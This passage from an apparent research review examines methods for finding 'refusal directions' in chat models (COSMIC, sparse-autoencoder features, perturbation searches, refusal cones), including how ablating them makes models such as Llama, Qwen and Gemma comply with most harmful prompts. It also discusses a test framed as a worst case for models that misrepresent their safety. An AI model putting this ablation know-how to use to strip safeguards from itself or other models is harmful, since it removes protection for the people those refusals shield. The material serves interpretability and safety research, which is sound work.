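Siu and colleagues measured these induced refusal rates by phrase matching, which they criticise as unreliable when others use it to select a direction. Phrase matching misses some refusals, so some of the low rates may be underestimates. Their evaluation still depends on a phrase list for harmless prompts and a judge model for harmful ones, although the selection step needs neither.

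Plain ablation had side effects similar to those of earlier methods. Ablating COSMIC's directions changed scores on two reasoning benchmarks by less than three points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell in all eight models, by 0.5 to 4.6 points, compared with 1.4 to 8.0 points for the directions chosen using refusal words. Siu and colleagues caution that such differences are hard to interpret because the interventions differ in how much refusal they remove.

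### The failure on Gemma-2-27B

COSMIC failed on Gemma-2-27B when it used plain ablation. Ablating the chosen direction left the model complying with 0% of harmful prompts, and adding it made the model refuse only about 2% of harmless ones. This may be partly because the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts are unusually similar.

COSMIC chose a candidate from the input to layer 0, the first layer, which suggests a more specific explanation. Attention has not yet brought in any information from the request at that point, and the template tokens are the same in every prompt, so the difference between the harmful and harmless means should be zero, apart from rounding errors. Adding or ablating a zero vector does nothing, which fits the results.

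COSMIC can select a candidate that does nothing, because that candidate's score is twice the cosine similarity between the unmodified activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If these activations are already very similar, the score is close to 2. The filters don't exclude this candidate, since it causes no side effects and comes from an early layer. Arditi and colleagues require the selected direction to induce refusal on harmless prompts, which a zero vector would not do.

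The two-dimensional example can reproduce the problem. Suppose every activation also contains the same constant vector (10, 10). The harmless mean becomes (11, 9) and the harmful mean (14, 13). The difference between them is still (3, 4), but their cosine similarity rises from 0.141 to 0.998, and the scores change as follows:

| Intervention | Score with the original means | Score after adding (10, 10) to both |
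|---|---|---|
| None (zero vector) | 0.283 | 1.996 |
| (3, 0), plain ablation | −0.076 | 1.618 |
| (3, 4), plain ablation | 1.990 | 1.239 |
| (3, 4), ACE | 2.000 | 2.000 |

With plain ablation, doing nothing and (3, 0) now both score higher than the correct direction. With ACE, the correct direction still scores highest, but its lead over doing nothing shrinks from 1.717 to 0.004.

Gemma-2-27B shows a similar pattern. With ACE, COSMIC chose a direction from layer 21 that led the model to comply with 53% of harmful prompts and refuse 76% of harmless ones. (In their discussion of limitations, Siu and colleagues write that they could not ablate refusal in this model under ACE, which is hard to reconcile with the 53% in their results.)

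The calculation also counts against one of COSMIC's arguments for cosine similarity. Adding the same vector to two others changes the cosine between them, so cosine similarity depends on where the origin of the activation space lies. COSMIC argues that it does not, and that cosine similarity therefore suits both plain ablation and ACE.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found the same weakness when cosine similarity is used to score how well a concept describes what a single neuron responds to. Adding 1 to all the neurons' activations made cosine similarity almost useless and left the other measures unchanged. The paper recommends subtracting the mean before taking the cosine. For COSMIC, a simpler precaution would be to reject any candidate that does not score clearly higher than a zero vector.

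### Forcing a model to refuse everything

Siu and colleagues also tested COSMIC on models that refuse every request. They used a system prompt that instructed six models to answer every message with the same refusal sentence. Selecting a direction by refusal words cannot work here because the replies to harmful and harmless prompts are identical.

In one version of the test, Siu and colleagues added the instruction only to the validation prompts, so it could affect which candidate was chosen but not the candidates themselves. In another version, they added it to the training prompts as well. They then removed the instruction and measured how well the chosen directions worked on ordinary test prompts. The table gives the resulting harmful-compliance rates. With ACE, adding the instruction only to the validation prompts gave the same rates as the normal setting.

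| Model | Plain ablation: normal | Plain: validation forced | Plain: both forced | ACE: normal or validation forced | ACE: both forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
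| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

When only the validation prompts carried the instruction, COSMIC chose the same token position and layer as in the normal setting in 10 of 12 cases. One exception was Gemma-2-27B under plain ablation, where it again chose layer 0 but a different token position, as expected if all the candidates from that layer were zero vectors with the same score. The other was Qwen2.5-72B, where COSMIC moved from layer 49 to layer 58 with almost no change in compliance.

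It is unclear why the induced refusal rate in Llama-3.1-70B fell from 0.70 to 0.46. COSMIC chose the same position and layer as before under the plain method, and the training prompts had not changed, so the direction should have been identical and the selection step cannot explain the drop.

The directions were often much worse when the training prompts carried the instruction too. With ACE, compliance fell by at least 0.33 in five of the six models. Under plain ablation, compliance in Qwen2.5-72B fell to 0.17, from 0.89 when only the validation prompts carried the instruction. COSMIC picked the same token and layer in both versions, so this drop came entirely from extraction. In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance under plain ablation rose from 0.63 to 0.84, which suggests that its usual direction was not the best one available.

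A researcher who had only a model that refused everything would face a harder problem, because both the training and validation prompts would produce refusals. COSMIC's selection step is robust to forced refusal, but it can only choose among the candidates it receives.

Siu and colleagues present this test as a worst case for models that misrepresent their own safety or abilities, and conclude that COSMIC can distinguish genuine refusals from deceptive outputs. The test is a weak stand-in for deception because the models followed an explicit instruction to repeat a sentence, and the setup gave them no reason to hide how they represented the request. Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in content, so their activations would differ even if the model treated them alike. Finding a difference therefore does not show what the model would have done without the instruction.

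### Restoring refusal in weakly aligned models

Siu and colleagues also tested whether COSMIC could find a direction that would restore refusal in five models that rarely refuse, without making them refuse harmless requests. Three were standard chat models from which they had first removed refusal by ablation. The other two were community models fine-tuned to comply with almost any request.

For this test, the researchers restricted the evaluation layers to the second half of the network, to match the pattern they had seen in ordinary chat models. This makes the procedure less automatic, since someone has to know in advance that the usual rule for choosing layers needs correcting.

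COSMIC applied the directions with ACE at three strengths. At α = 1, compliance with harmful prompts fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, while compliance with harmless prompts changed little. Stronger steering did not steadily increase refusal in any of the five models. At α = 2 and α = 3, Gemma-2-9B complied with more harmful prompts than it had without steering. At α = 2, one of the community models returned to about its original level of compliance.

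If refusal were a linear or affine function of the activations and the direction were correct, increasing α should always increase refusal. Siu and colleagues conclude that either the function has a different form or the difference in means is not the right direction for these models.

ACE's formula suggests why the effect at α = 1 was so small. This setting gives every prompt the average value that harmful prompts already have along the direction, so it does not push the average harmful prompt any further towards refusal at the token where the direction was extracted. In the two-dimensional example, ACE first moves the harmful mean from (4, 3) to (1, −1), then adds (3, 4) and returns it to (4, 3). The intervention can still have an effect by raising prompts that start below the average, or by changing activations at other tokens. Higher values of α do push the average harmful prompt further,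 but the results became erratic at those settings.

In ordinary chat models, adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse nearly everything. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu and colleagues did not test steering towards refusal because it was known to cause indiscriminate refusal, citing the COSMIC paper among their evidence. The weakly aligned models may therefore have a low rate of false refusals because it is hard to make them refuse at all.

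### When activations and behaviour disagree

COSMIC assumes that if an intervention makes activations resemble those of refused prompts, the model will refuse. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a similar assumption fails for some directions. Examples of a concept have high values along these directions, but adding them suppresses the concept and subtracting them promotes it. Adding such a direction always increases an activation's projection on it, regardless of how the model's behaviour changes.

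These inverted directions occur in the outputs of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. COSMIC takes its candidates from the residual stream and usually measures their effects in later layers, so it may be less vulnerable to them. Still, its score does not measure whether the model's behaviour changes in the expected way.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) is more favourable to selection by activations. It uses a measure of how well activations align to narrow the search to layers likely to be good for steering, then makes the final choice by having a language model judge the resulting text. Layers with high alignment were more likely to produce strong effects, but success also depended on the strength of the intervention. COSMIC does not search for the best strength, and its results on weakly aligned models show how much the strength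 can matter.

Reasoning models pose the same problem for COSMIC as for refusal words, because COSMIC measures activations only for the first token of the output. Yang and colleagues found that steering a DeepSeek reasoning model reversed refusals in 39% of cases when they kept the original chain of thought fixed, and in 70% when they removed it. Text after the first token therefore helps determine whether the model refuses, and COSMIC's score could miss its influence.

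### How later studies choose directions

Several later studies of refusal select directions by their effects on the model's output. *SteeringSafety* comes from the same research group as COSMIC, but for each method it uses a grid search, which tries every second layer between 25% and 80% of the way through the network and keeps the one that performs best on validation prompts. This range excludes the layer-0 candidate that COSMIC chose for Gemma-2-27B.

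*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) goes further by testing the direction from every layer and keeping the one that produces the highest harmful-compliance rate. Both studies take directions only from the last template token, so they have at most one candidate per layer. With so few candidates, measuring behaviour directly is practical, and a score based on activations offers less of an advantage.

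Other researchers have kept the three scores that Arditi and colleagues introduced. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) uses them with the same numbers of training and validation prompts as Arditi and colleagues. *What Drives Representation Steering?* also uses them, except that it computes the bypass score by subtracting the candidate direction instead of ablating it. As a result, most of the evidence for COSMIC still comes from the experiments in the COSMIC paper. These choices do not show that COSMIC works badly, since none of these studies was designed to compare selection methods.

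### The role of labelled prompts

COSMIC selects a direction using labelled prompts, without a list of refusal words or a judge. The labels define the two groups whose means it subtracts. They also determine which layers it uses for evaluation, which activations it uses as the target for an intervention, and which prompts it uses to check for side effects.

COSMIC could select a refusal direction even when every reply was the same refusal sentence because people had already sorted the prompts into two groups. If they had instead separated chemistry prompts from the rest, COSMIC would have looked for a direction that made chemistry prompts resemble the others, and its score would not have shown that this direction had little to do with refusal.

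## Can a refusal direction be found without labelled prompts?

Researchers can search for directions without labelled prompts, but in the studies so far they have needed labels, a judge or their own reading of the replies to recognise which direction concerns refusal. COSMIC and the older procedures start from two groups of prompts and look for what separates them. Other methods first collect directions that score highly on some general measure, such as how well they describe the model's activations or how strongly they affect its later layers. Researchers then work out what each direction does.

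### How a sparse autoencoder produces candidates

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder stores one direction d for each feature and adds up the active ones:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + b

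Here b is a constant vector. Training makes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping few features active. Some SAEs limit the number of active features by penalising feature strengths, while a TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a TopK SAE on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model. The SAE had 24,576 features, of which 32 could be active at once.

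Suppose many activations contain a multiple of (3, 4), the refusal direction in the earlier two-dimensional example. A dictionary with only a horizontal and a vertical direction can reconstruct (3, 4) perfectly, but it needs two features, with strengths 3 and 4. A dictionary that includes (0.6, 0.8) needs one feature, with strength 5. Training favours the sparser solution, so the dictionary can include the refusal direction even though nobody labelled any prompts. If the training text contains few refusals, however, leaving this direction out increases the training loss only slightly.

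Researchers intervene on a feature by changing its strength while leaving the other features and the reconstruction error unchanged. Setting the strength to zero resembles directional ablation but removes less, because other active features may point partly along the same direction. Fixing the strength at a high value, called clamping, resembles activation addition.

### How a feature gets its name

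The features of a trained SAE have numbers but no names. The easiest way to name them is to have another language model explain what each one represents. The website Neuronpedia, for example, uses GPT-4o-mini to describe each feature from the passages that activate it most.

These explanations have been a poor guide to refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked up the explanations for features whose removal affected refusal in two chat models. Some mentioned harm or violence, but most concerned punctuation or programming. The researchers also labelled features by the kinds of harmful prompt that activated them, then asked three people to assign labels from the same set, using the explanations and top passages. The labels agreed in only 13.42% of cases.

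Features can also be compared by how often they fire. Joad and colleagues score each feature by the share of refused harmful prompts that activate it, minus the share of answered harmless prompts that do. A feature active on 90% of the first group and 5% of the second would score 0.85. This score requires labels for both the prompts and the replies, which is more supervision than a basic difference in means requires.

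A high firing rate does not show that a feature causes refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied how Qwen3-1.7B declines factual questions it cannot answer, which is a different behaviour from refusing harmful requests. One feature linked to apologies fired on 97% of the refusals, yet adding its direction never made a reply open with an apology.

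Another feature, number 2191, fired on every refusal and on 49% of the wrong answers. Adding its direction made the model open its reply with typical refusal wording, such as "As", on all 30 questions it had previously answered wrongly. But only about a third of those replies went on to refuse, about the same share as when the model was forced to start with the same word. The feature therefore promotes an opening word rather than controlling refusal, which a test of the first token alone would not have shown.

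### Refusal features in chat models

O'Brien and colleagues describe feature steering as unsupervised. They gave Phi-3 Mini one hand-written request for a petrol bomb manual and listed the features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. This left fewer than 100 candidates. They then clamped candidates to a high value on 250 prompts from the WildGuard test set and chose the feature that most consistently increased refusal of unsafe prompts.

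The table compares clamping this feature at two strengths with the unmodified model and with a system prompt that asks the model to consider safety. Refusal rates are for WildGuard prompts.

| Condition | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU score | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
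| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping the feature can cause refusal, but it also lowers benchmark scores. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark replies, so over-refusal does not explain the lower scores. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the model instead became much more likely to answer C. Clamping a feature for Western philosophy, which they had found in the same refusal, sometimes lowered the scores even more. The damage may therefore come from holding any feature at a high value throughout the text.

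In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) started with a refusal direction computed from labelled prompts as a difference in means. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they kept the SAE features that pointed most nearly along this direction. They then estimated how much each feature affected the choice between "I" and the first token of a compliant reply. The estimate multiplies the change in a feature's strength by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with the feature. One backward pass gives the gradients for all features, so they don't have to be tested separately.

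When Yeo and colleagues skipped the first step and searched all the features, this estimate often picked irrelevant ones. Their method therefore relied heavily on the labelled direction to find refusal features, and they acknowledge that their results depend on its quality. They also used SAEs trained on base models, which have had no chat training, and suggest that SAEs trained on chat models would give more interpretable features.

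They then repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request to separate features for harm from features for refusal. They treated the features common to all seven categories as refusal features (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and the rest as representing particular kinds of harm.

Suppressing the harm features lowered the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets of features 100 times as large lowered it by 5% and 19%. This supports the idea that the harm features help activate the refusal features.

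Yeo and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate plainly worded harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested the classifiers on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. A classifier that used only the refusal features classified 85% of these requests as harmless in Gemma and 66% in Llama. With full activations, the figures were 52% in Gemma and 3% in Llama. The refusal features thus seem to track whether the model refuses more closely than whether the request is harmful.

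### Features that stay silent until others are removed

Prakash and colleagues studied the same two models, also starting from a labelled direction. They discarded features whose removal barely changed the probability of "I", which left 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma across 861 harmful prompts. As a causal test, they ablated the features selected for each prompt, and Llama complied with 70% of the prompts and Gemma with 33%. Ablating the same number of random active features changed no replies in Llama and five in Gemma.

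They also tried a version of O'Brien and colleagues' first step, which selects features by their activity without using the labelled direction. Ablating those features produced compliance rates of at most 7% in Llama and 10% in Gemma.

In Llama, 77 of the selected features were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter, and in Gemma 1,656 were. Leaving these features out of the ablation reduced the number of prompts with which the model complied from about 600 to 372 in Llama, and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though ablating an inactive feature should have no effect.

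Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model has backup features. Ablating active features in earlier layers switches on inactive ones in later layers, which help preserve the refusal. If this is right, a search that ranks features by how often they fire on ordinary prompts will miss the backups.

The evidence for backups in Llama is weaker than it appears. About 74% of its silent features became active on system tokens, and roughly 97% of those fired on the beginning-of-text token. This token comes before the request, so its activation cannot depend on what the user asked. Yeo and colleagues excluded the same token because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative. Ablating features there may disturb the model more generally.

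Gemma's silent features fired on a wider range of tokens. Amplifying them made the model describe meditation as harmful and, at higher strengths, refuse to discuss it. The same test in Llama produced garbled replies containing the word "no".

A refusal feature found in one SAE may also have no close match in another SAE trained on the same model. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

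### Searching for changes with large effects

An SAE needs a large body of text. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024) describes a search that can work with a single prompt. It adds a vector θ at an early layer and adjusts it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, the search solves

maximise Σ ‖a(θ) − a(0)‖² subject to ‖θ‖ = R

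where a(0) is the later activation without the vector, a(θ) is the activation with it, and the sum runs over token positions. The limit R is essential, since a large enough vector in almost any direction would change the later layers. If R is too small, nothing interesting happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish.

The reasoning is that a small change with a large effect probably lies along a direction that later layers use. Suppose the layers in between multiply the horizontal entry of an activation by 10 and the vertical entry by 0.1. Adding a horizontal vector of length 1 changes the later activation by 10 units, while adding a vertical one changes it by only 0.1, so the search picks the horizontal direction. The search needs no description of the behaviour that this direction controls. Random vectors of the same length usually did no more than rephrase the model's reply.

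The search can produce a series of vectors by requiring each new one to be perpendicular to those already found. It produced 32 from one harmful prompt in Qwen-14B-Chat. Most of them changed only the wording of the refusal, but a few changed whether the model refused. Subtracting one of these made the model refuse harmless questions, such as how to tie shoes. On an arithmetic prompt in a smaller model, the search found a vector for step-by-step reasoning, which raised accuracy from 11% to 63%.

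*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) describes a version that needs less computation. Adding a small vector θ at an earlier layer changes the activations at a later layer by approximately Jθ, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each later activation changes per unit change in each earlier one. Under this approximation, the vector of a given length with the largest effect points along the top singular vector of J, which standard linear algebra can find.

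On tests of AI risk, this method and the original search steered more strongly than contrastive activation addition, which uses labelled pairs, and transferred better to other tests. The two methods performed about equally when judged by token probabilities, but the original did modestly better in written replies. Both found steering vectors most easily on prompts where the model could plausibly respond either way, so prompts that the model always refuses may be a poor choice for the search.

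A direction that strongly affects behaviour may not be the only one that does so. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* reports hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors that produced very similar behaviour. *Deep Causal Transcoding* trains a small network to imitate how changes at an early layer affect a much later one, aiming to describe the model's directions more fully. The network's input directions can then be used to steer the model, and its output directions can be ablated.

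### Contrasts without labelled answers

An earlier method, contrast-consistent search, needs pairs of statements but no correct answers. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to find out what a model represents as true. A researcher writes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trains a probe on the model's activations. If the probe gives the two versions probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true, its loss is

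loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term prevents the probe from always outputting 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The loss is not defined in terms of truth, so a probe could satisfy it by detecting any property that holds for exactly one version of each pair. A probe and its exact opposite also have the same loss, so someone must decide afterwards which end of the direction means "true". To use the method for refusal, a researcher would have to write pairs about whether a request should be declined, and so name the concept in advance.

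*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) uses a similar contrast to steer a model. The method inserts the words "honest" and "dishonest" into 800 pairs of otherwise identical prompts and reads the activations before the model replies. No one labels or compares answers. The method then trains an adjustable change to the model to move its activations in opposite directions at settings +1 and −1. Part of the loss is the product of two cosines, each comparing one movement with the original difference between the prompts. If the cosines are 0.8 and −0.7, the product is −0.56, and the negative sign shows that the movements are opposed. Other terms in the loss keep the replies coherent and the effects in a consistent order.

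This is an intermediate case because a person names the concept with two words before training, then uses a small validation set to find out which setting produces honesty. The method was also imprecise. It changed 29.9% of Gemma-3-1B's answers that concerned honesty in moral dilemmas, and 47.0% of its answers to control questions about topics such as mathematics and favourite colours. A simple instruction changed 10.0% and 13.4%, respectively. Clark's experiments steer honesty and other values, so they don't show how well the method would isolate refusal.

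### Using the model's own replies

A model's randomly sampled replies to the same prompt vary, and this variation can be used to find directions. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, sampled 30 replies to each prompt, averaged the activations over each reply, and took the two axes along which the averages varied most. A language model then compared texts steered towards the two ends of each axis and named the axis, for example "formality".

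For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the names matched a style that human annotators had independently said they would like to control. For a DeepSeek model, only 35.3% did, because its main axes mostly reflected the structure of the text. The same analysis of the text alone, without the model's activations, reached 38.4%.

The method can find only what varies between samples. If a model refuses a prompt all 30 times, the main axes might reflect differences in the length or tone of the refusals. To find refusal, a researcher would need prompts that the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses.

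Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, instead sort sampled replies into groups. They sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions, then recorded what each answer meant and how strongly different features of the prompt contributed to its words. Their procedure favours a small number of groups whose members are similar in both meaning and feature contributions, without needing a target answer. It could in principle separate refusals of a borderline request that use different internal mechanisms, but the experiments concern question answering.

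### Where the labels return

The methods differ in what a person supplies and in when that happens:

| Method | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features ranked by firing rate | General text | Labelled prompts and replies |
| SAE features from one refusal | A prompt the model is known to refuse | Safe and unsafe prompts, and a measure of refusal |
| SAE features near a known direction | Labelled prompts and the refusal token "I" | A classifier for replies |
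| Perturbation search | One or more prompts, two layers, a size limit | A reader or judge for the steered replies |
| Contrast-consistent search | Pairs of opposite answers | A decision about which end means "true" |
| AntiPaSTO | Two contrasting words and a template | A small validation set |
| Sampled replies | A prompt on which replies vary | A reader or judge to name the axes or groups |

"Unsupervised" can mean that a method uses no labelled data, or that it also doesn't specify a concept in advance. Cyberey, Ji and Evans, in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, extract a vector without labelled data, but they decide beforehand that it should represent gender. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* argues that searching for a concept chosen in advance tends to confirm what researchers already expect. It reports training 20 add-on modules to make a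 model behave in new ways without specifying how. Five corresponded to interpretable vectors, and identifying them required a judge model.

A feature chosen from thousands may also match refusal only by chance. Suppose that each of 32,768 features fires at random on half of all prompts, and a researcher compares five refused prompts with five answered ones. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing on all five refused prompts and none of the answered ones, so about 32 features would separate the groups perfectly by luck. Guarding against this requires either more labelled prompts or an intervention on the features and some way to recognise refusal in the replies.

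Refusals can sometimes be distinguished in a model's activations without labels. Kazei found that activations for refusals formed a distinct cluster in the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B when plotted along the two axes of greatest variation. At an earlier layer, a classifier given only two such axes separated refusals from wrong answers with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for always guessing "wrong". But training that classifier still required labels, and 330 of the 784 questions came from files written to elicit refusals. In a set with few refusals, the axes of greatest variation could easily have reflected something else.

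A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Kazei searched all 32,768 SAE features for one that marked wrong answers and found only features for topic, phrasing and format. The SAE accounted for about half of the variation in the activations, so a signal for wrong answers could lie in the other half. Likewise, a model may have a refusal direction even if no SAE feature matches it.

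## Is refusal carried by one direction or by several?

One direction is often enough to control whether a model refuses harmful requests, but other directions can also work. Most of the methods described so far extract candidate directions from activations and then test their effects. A method that instead starts from the desired effects can keep searching after it finds one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, ran such a search on seven chat models and found regions of directions that control refusal.

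### Learning a direction from its effects

The search starts with a random vector r and improves it by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes r a little in whatever way most reduces a number called the loss. The model itself doesn't change. The loss has three terms, and the weights λ set how much each one counts:

loss = λ₁ × ablation loss + λ₂ × addition loss + λ₃ × retain loss

- The ablation loss is low when the model, with r ablated, is likely to answer a harmful prompt.
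- The addition loss is low when the model, with r added, is likely to refuse a harmless prompt.
- The retain loss is low when ablating r barely changes the model's replies to harmless prompts. It is the KL divergence between the output probabilities with and without ablation.

The ablation and addition losses are cross-entropies. Each is the average of −log p over the tokens of a target response, where p is the probability the model gives to each token. The loss is about 0.1 if every token has probability 0.9 and 2.3 if every token has probability 0.1.

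The method therefore needs prompts sorted into harmful and harmless, an answer to each harmful prompt, and both a refusal and a normal answer for each harmless one. Wollschläger and colleagues had each model write these targets so that they would match its usual style. They first found a difference-in-means direction, then ablated it to get answers to harmful prompts and added it to get refusals of harmless ones. To choose among the last versions of r, they used the selection procedure from Arditi and colleagues, which relies on a list of refusal words. Their experiments so far show that gradient descent can improve on a known refusal direction, but not that it can find one without such help.

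Ablating the learned directions was about as effective as ablating the difference in means. On the main benchmark, the harmful-compliance rates of the two methods differed by at most 2.3 percentage points in all seven models. But the learned directions had smaller side effects. Ablating them lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.4 points, compared with 3.0 to 8.3 points for the difference in means.

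The search needs both the ablation loss and the addition loss. In Llama-3 8B, ablating a direction trained without the ablation loss produced a compliance rate of only about 20%, compared with over 80% when both terms had a reasonable weight. Training a direction to induce refusal therefore doesn't guarantee that the model depends on it to refuse.

### From one direction to a cone

To search for a region instead of a single direction, Wollschläger and colleagues train several perpendicular unit vectors b₁, b₂, …, bₙ together. The cone consists of all the combinations

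s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + … + sₙbₙ

in which no coefficient s is negative and at least one is positive. Two perpendicular vectors span a quarter of a plane, and three span a corner like the corner of a room. The cone excludes negative coefficients because adding −b₁ would push the model away from refusal.

At each step, the search samples directions from the cone and averages their losses. It then adds the average loss of the vectors b₁, …, bₙ, because they form the edges of the cone and tend to stop working first. Finally, it adjusts the vectors and makes them perpendicular again.

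A cone contains infinitely many directions, so the researchers drew 256 at random from each trained cone, ablated each direction separately, and measured the harmful-compliance rate. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

The count of five is approximate because it depends on how weak a direction can be and still count as controlling refusal. The least effective directions in the sample became much weaker as the number of dimensions grew. In Gemma 2 2B, they weakened sharply at five dimensions. In the Qwen2.5 family, they weakened less in larger models than in smaller ones, possibly because the larger models' activations have more entries (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one). Inducing refusal was easier than removing it, and nearly all the sampled directions could induce it, even in cones with many dimensions.

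Directions from the same cone do not all affect the same prompts. For each harmful prompt, the researchers tried a few directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one. This produced more compliance than randomly sampling the same number of replies under a single direction and keeping the most effective reply. The advantage disappeared with many samples.

### Why perpendicular directions can affect each other

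Ablating one of two perpendicular directions does not change an activation's projection on the other at the layer where the ablation takes place. It can change the projection at later layers, because those layers can use the ablated direction to compute what they write along the other.

For example, suppose a layer adds half of the horizontal entry to the vertical entry, so it turns (4, 3) into (4, 5). If a researcher first ablates the horizontal direction, the layer receives (0, 3) and leaves it unchanged. The vertical entry is then 3 instead of 5, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

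Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each direction separately on 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. To find such directions, they add a term to the loss that penalises changes in these cosines. They apply the penalty only to the first 90% of layers, because applying it too close to the output restricts the model too much.

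With this extra term, the search found five directions one after another, each trained to be independent of the difference in means and of the directions before it. They were all weaker than the difference in means but worked better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the first direction made the model comply with about 36% of harmful prompts, compared with 79% for the difference in means, and later directions generally had smaller effects.

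Ablating these directions together had a larger effect than ablating one, and ablating four or more outperformed ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers brought no such gain. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Representational independence means that neither direction affects how strongly the other is present, but a later component could still add the two together and base refusal on the total. This could happen in the last tenth of the layers, where independence is not constrained.

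### How many dimensions are enough?

Another way to count directions is to find the smallest set that gives full control over a behaviour. Wang and colleagues, who studied two chat models, call the size of this set the behaviour's steering dimensionality. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if control does not get worse as the number of dimensions rises to t, and barely improves beyond t. Both conditions must hold for adding directions and for ablating them, and incoherent replies count as failures.

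They built subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from 200 contrasting pairs for each of two kinds of refusal:

- For safety refusals, they compared harmful prompts with harmless ones.
- For what they call refusal in general contexts, they compared a harmless question followed by a refusal with the same question followed by a helpful reply.

They extracted the directions in three ways. Two were variants of principal component analysis, one of which does not subtract the mean. The third clustered the activation differences and used the average of each cluster as a direction. With a single cluster, this is the ordinary difference in means.

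The addition test used 50 harmless questions. The ablation test used four sets of 50 prompts: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless questions with an instruction to refuse everything. The model answered each prompt three times, and another language model judged the replies.

One dimension was enough to control safety refusals in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and further dimensions added little. All three ways of extracting a direction worked about equally well in Qwen, as did two of the three in Llama.

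Refusals that the model was merely instructed to give were much harder to control. Ablating the safety subspace did little to stop them, which fits the earlier finding that Llama-2 often still refuses after ablation if its system prompt tells it to avoid harmful content. Ablating subspaces built from the refusing and helpful replies, even with five dimensions, had little effect on any of the four prompt sets in Llama. In Qwen, it changed the refusals, but at three and five dimensions it also made many replies incoherent. Wang and colleagues suggest that these subspaces may overlap with representations the model needs for other purposes.

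When a single direction works, it proves that one dimension can be enough for that model and those prompts. The failure of five dimensions is weaker evidence, because it shows only that those particular five were inadequate. For the general refusals, the activations came from the end of a finished reply, so the directions may capture the style of refusing text rather than the earlier decision to refuse. A search that optimised the subspace for control, as Wollschläger and colleagues did for cones, might do better.

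*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that activations vary along more components in over-refusals than in refusals of harmful prompts. Over-refusal may therefore also involve more dimensions, but this variation does not establish how many directions are needed to control it.

In some models, one direction is not enough for safety refusals either. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) compared several extraction methods on Qwen3 reasoning models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Ablating one direction was effective in the two smaller models but had little effect in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, whichever method produced the direction. Ablating several directions together worked much better in the 8-billion-parameter model but only slightly better in the largest. Ablating random directions made no difference in these two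 models, so the extra effect did not come just from removing more of the activation.

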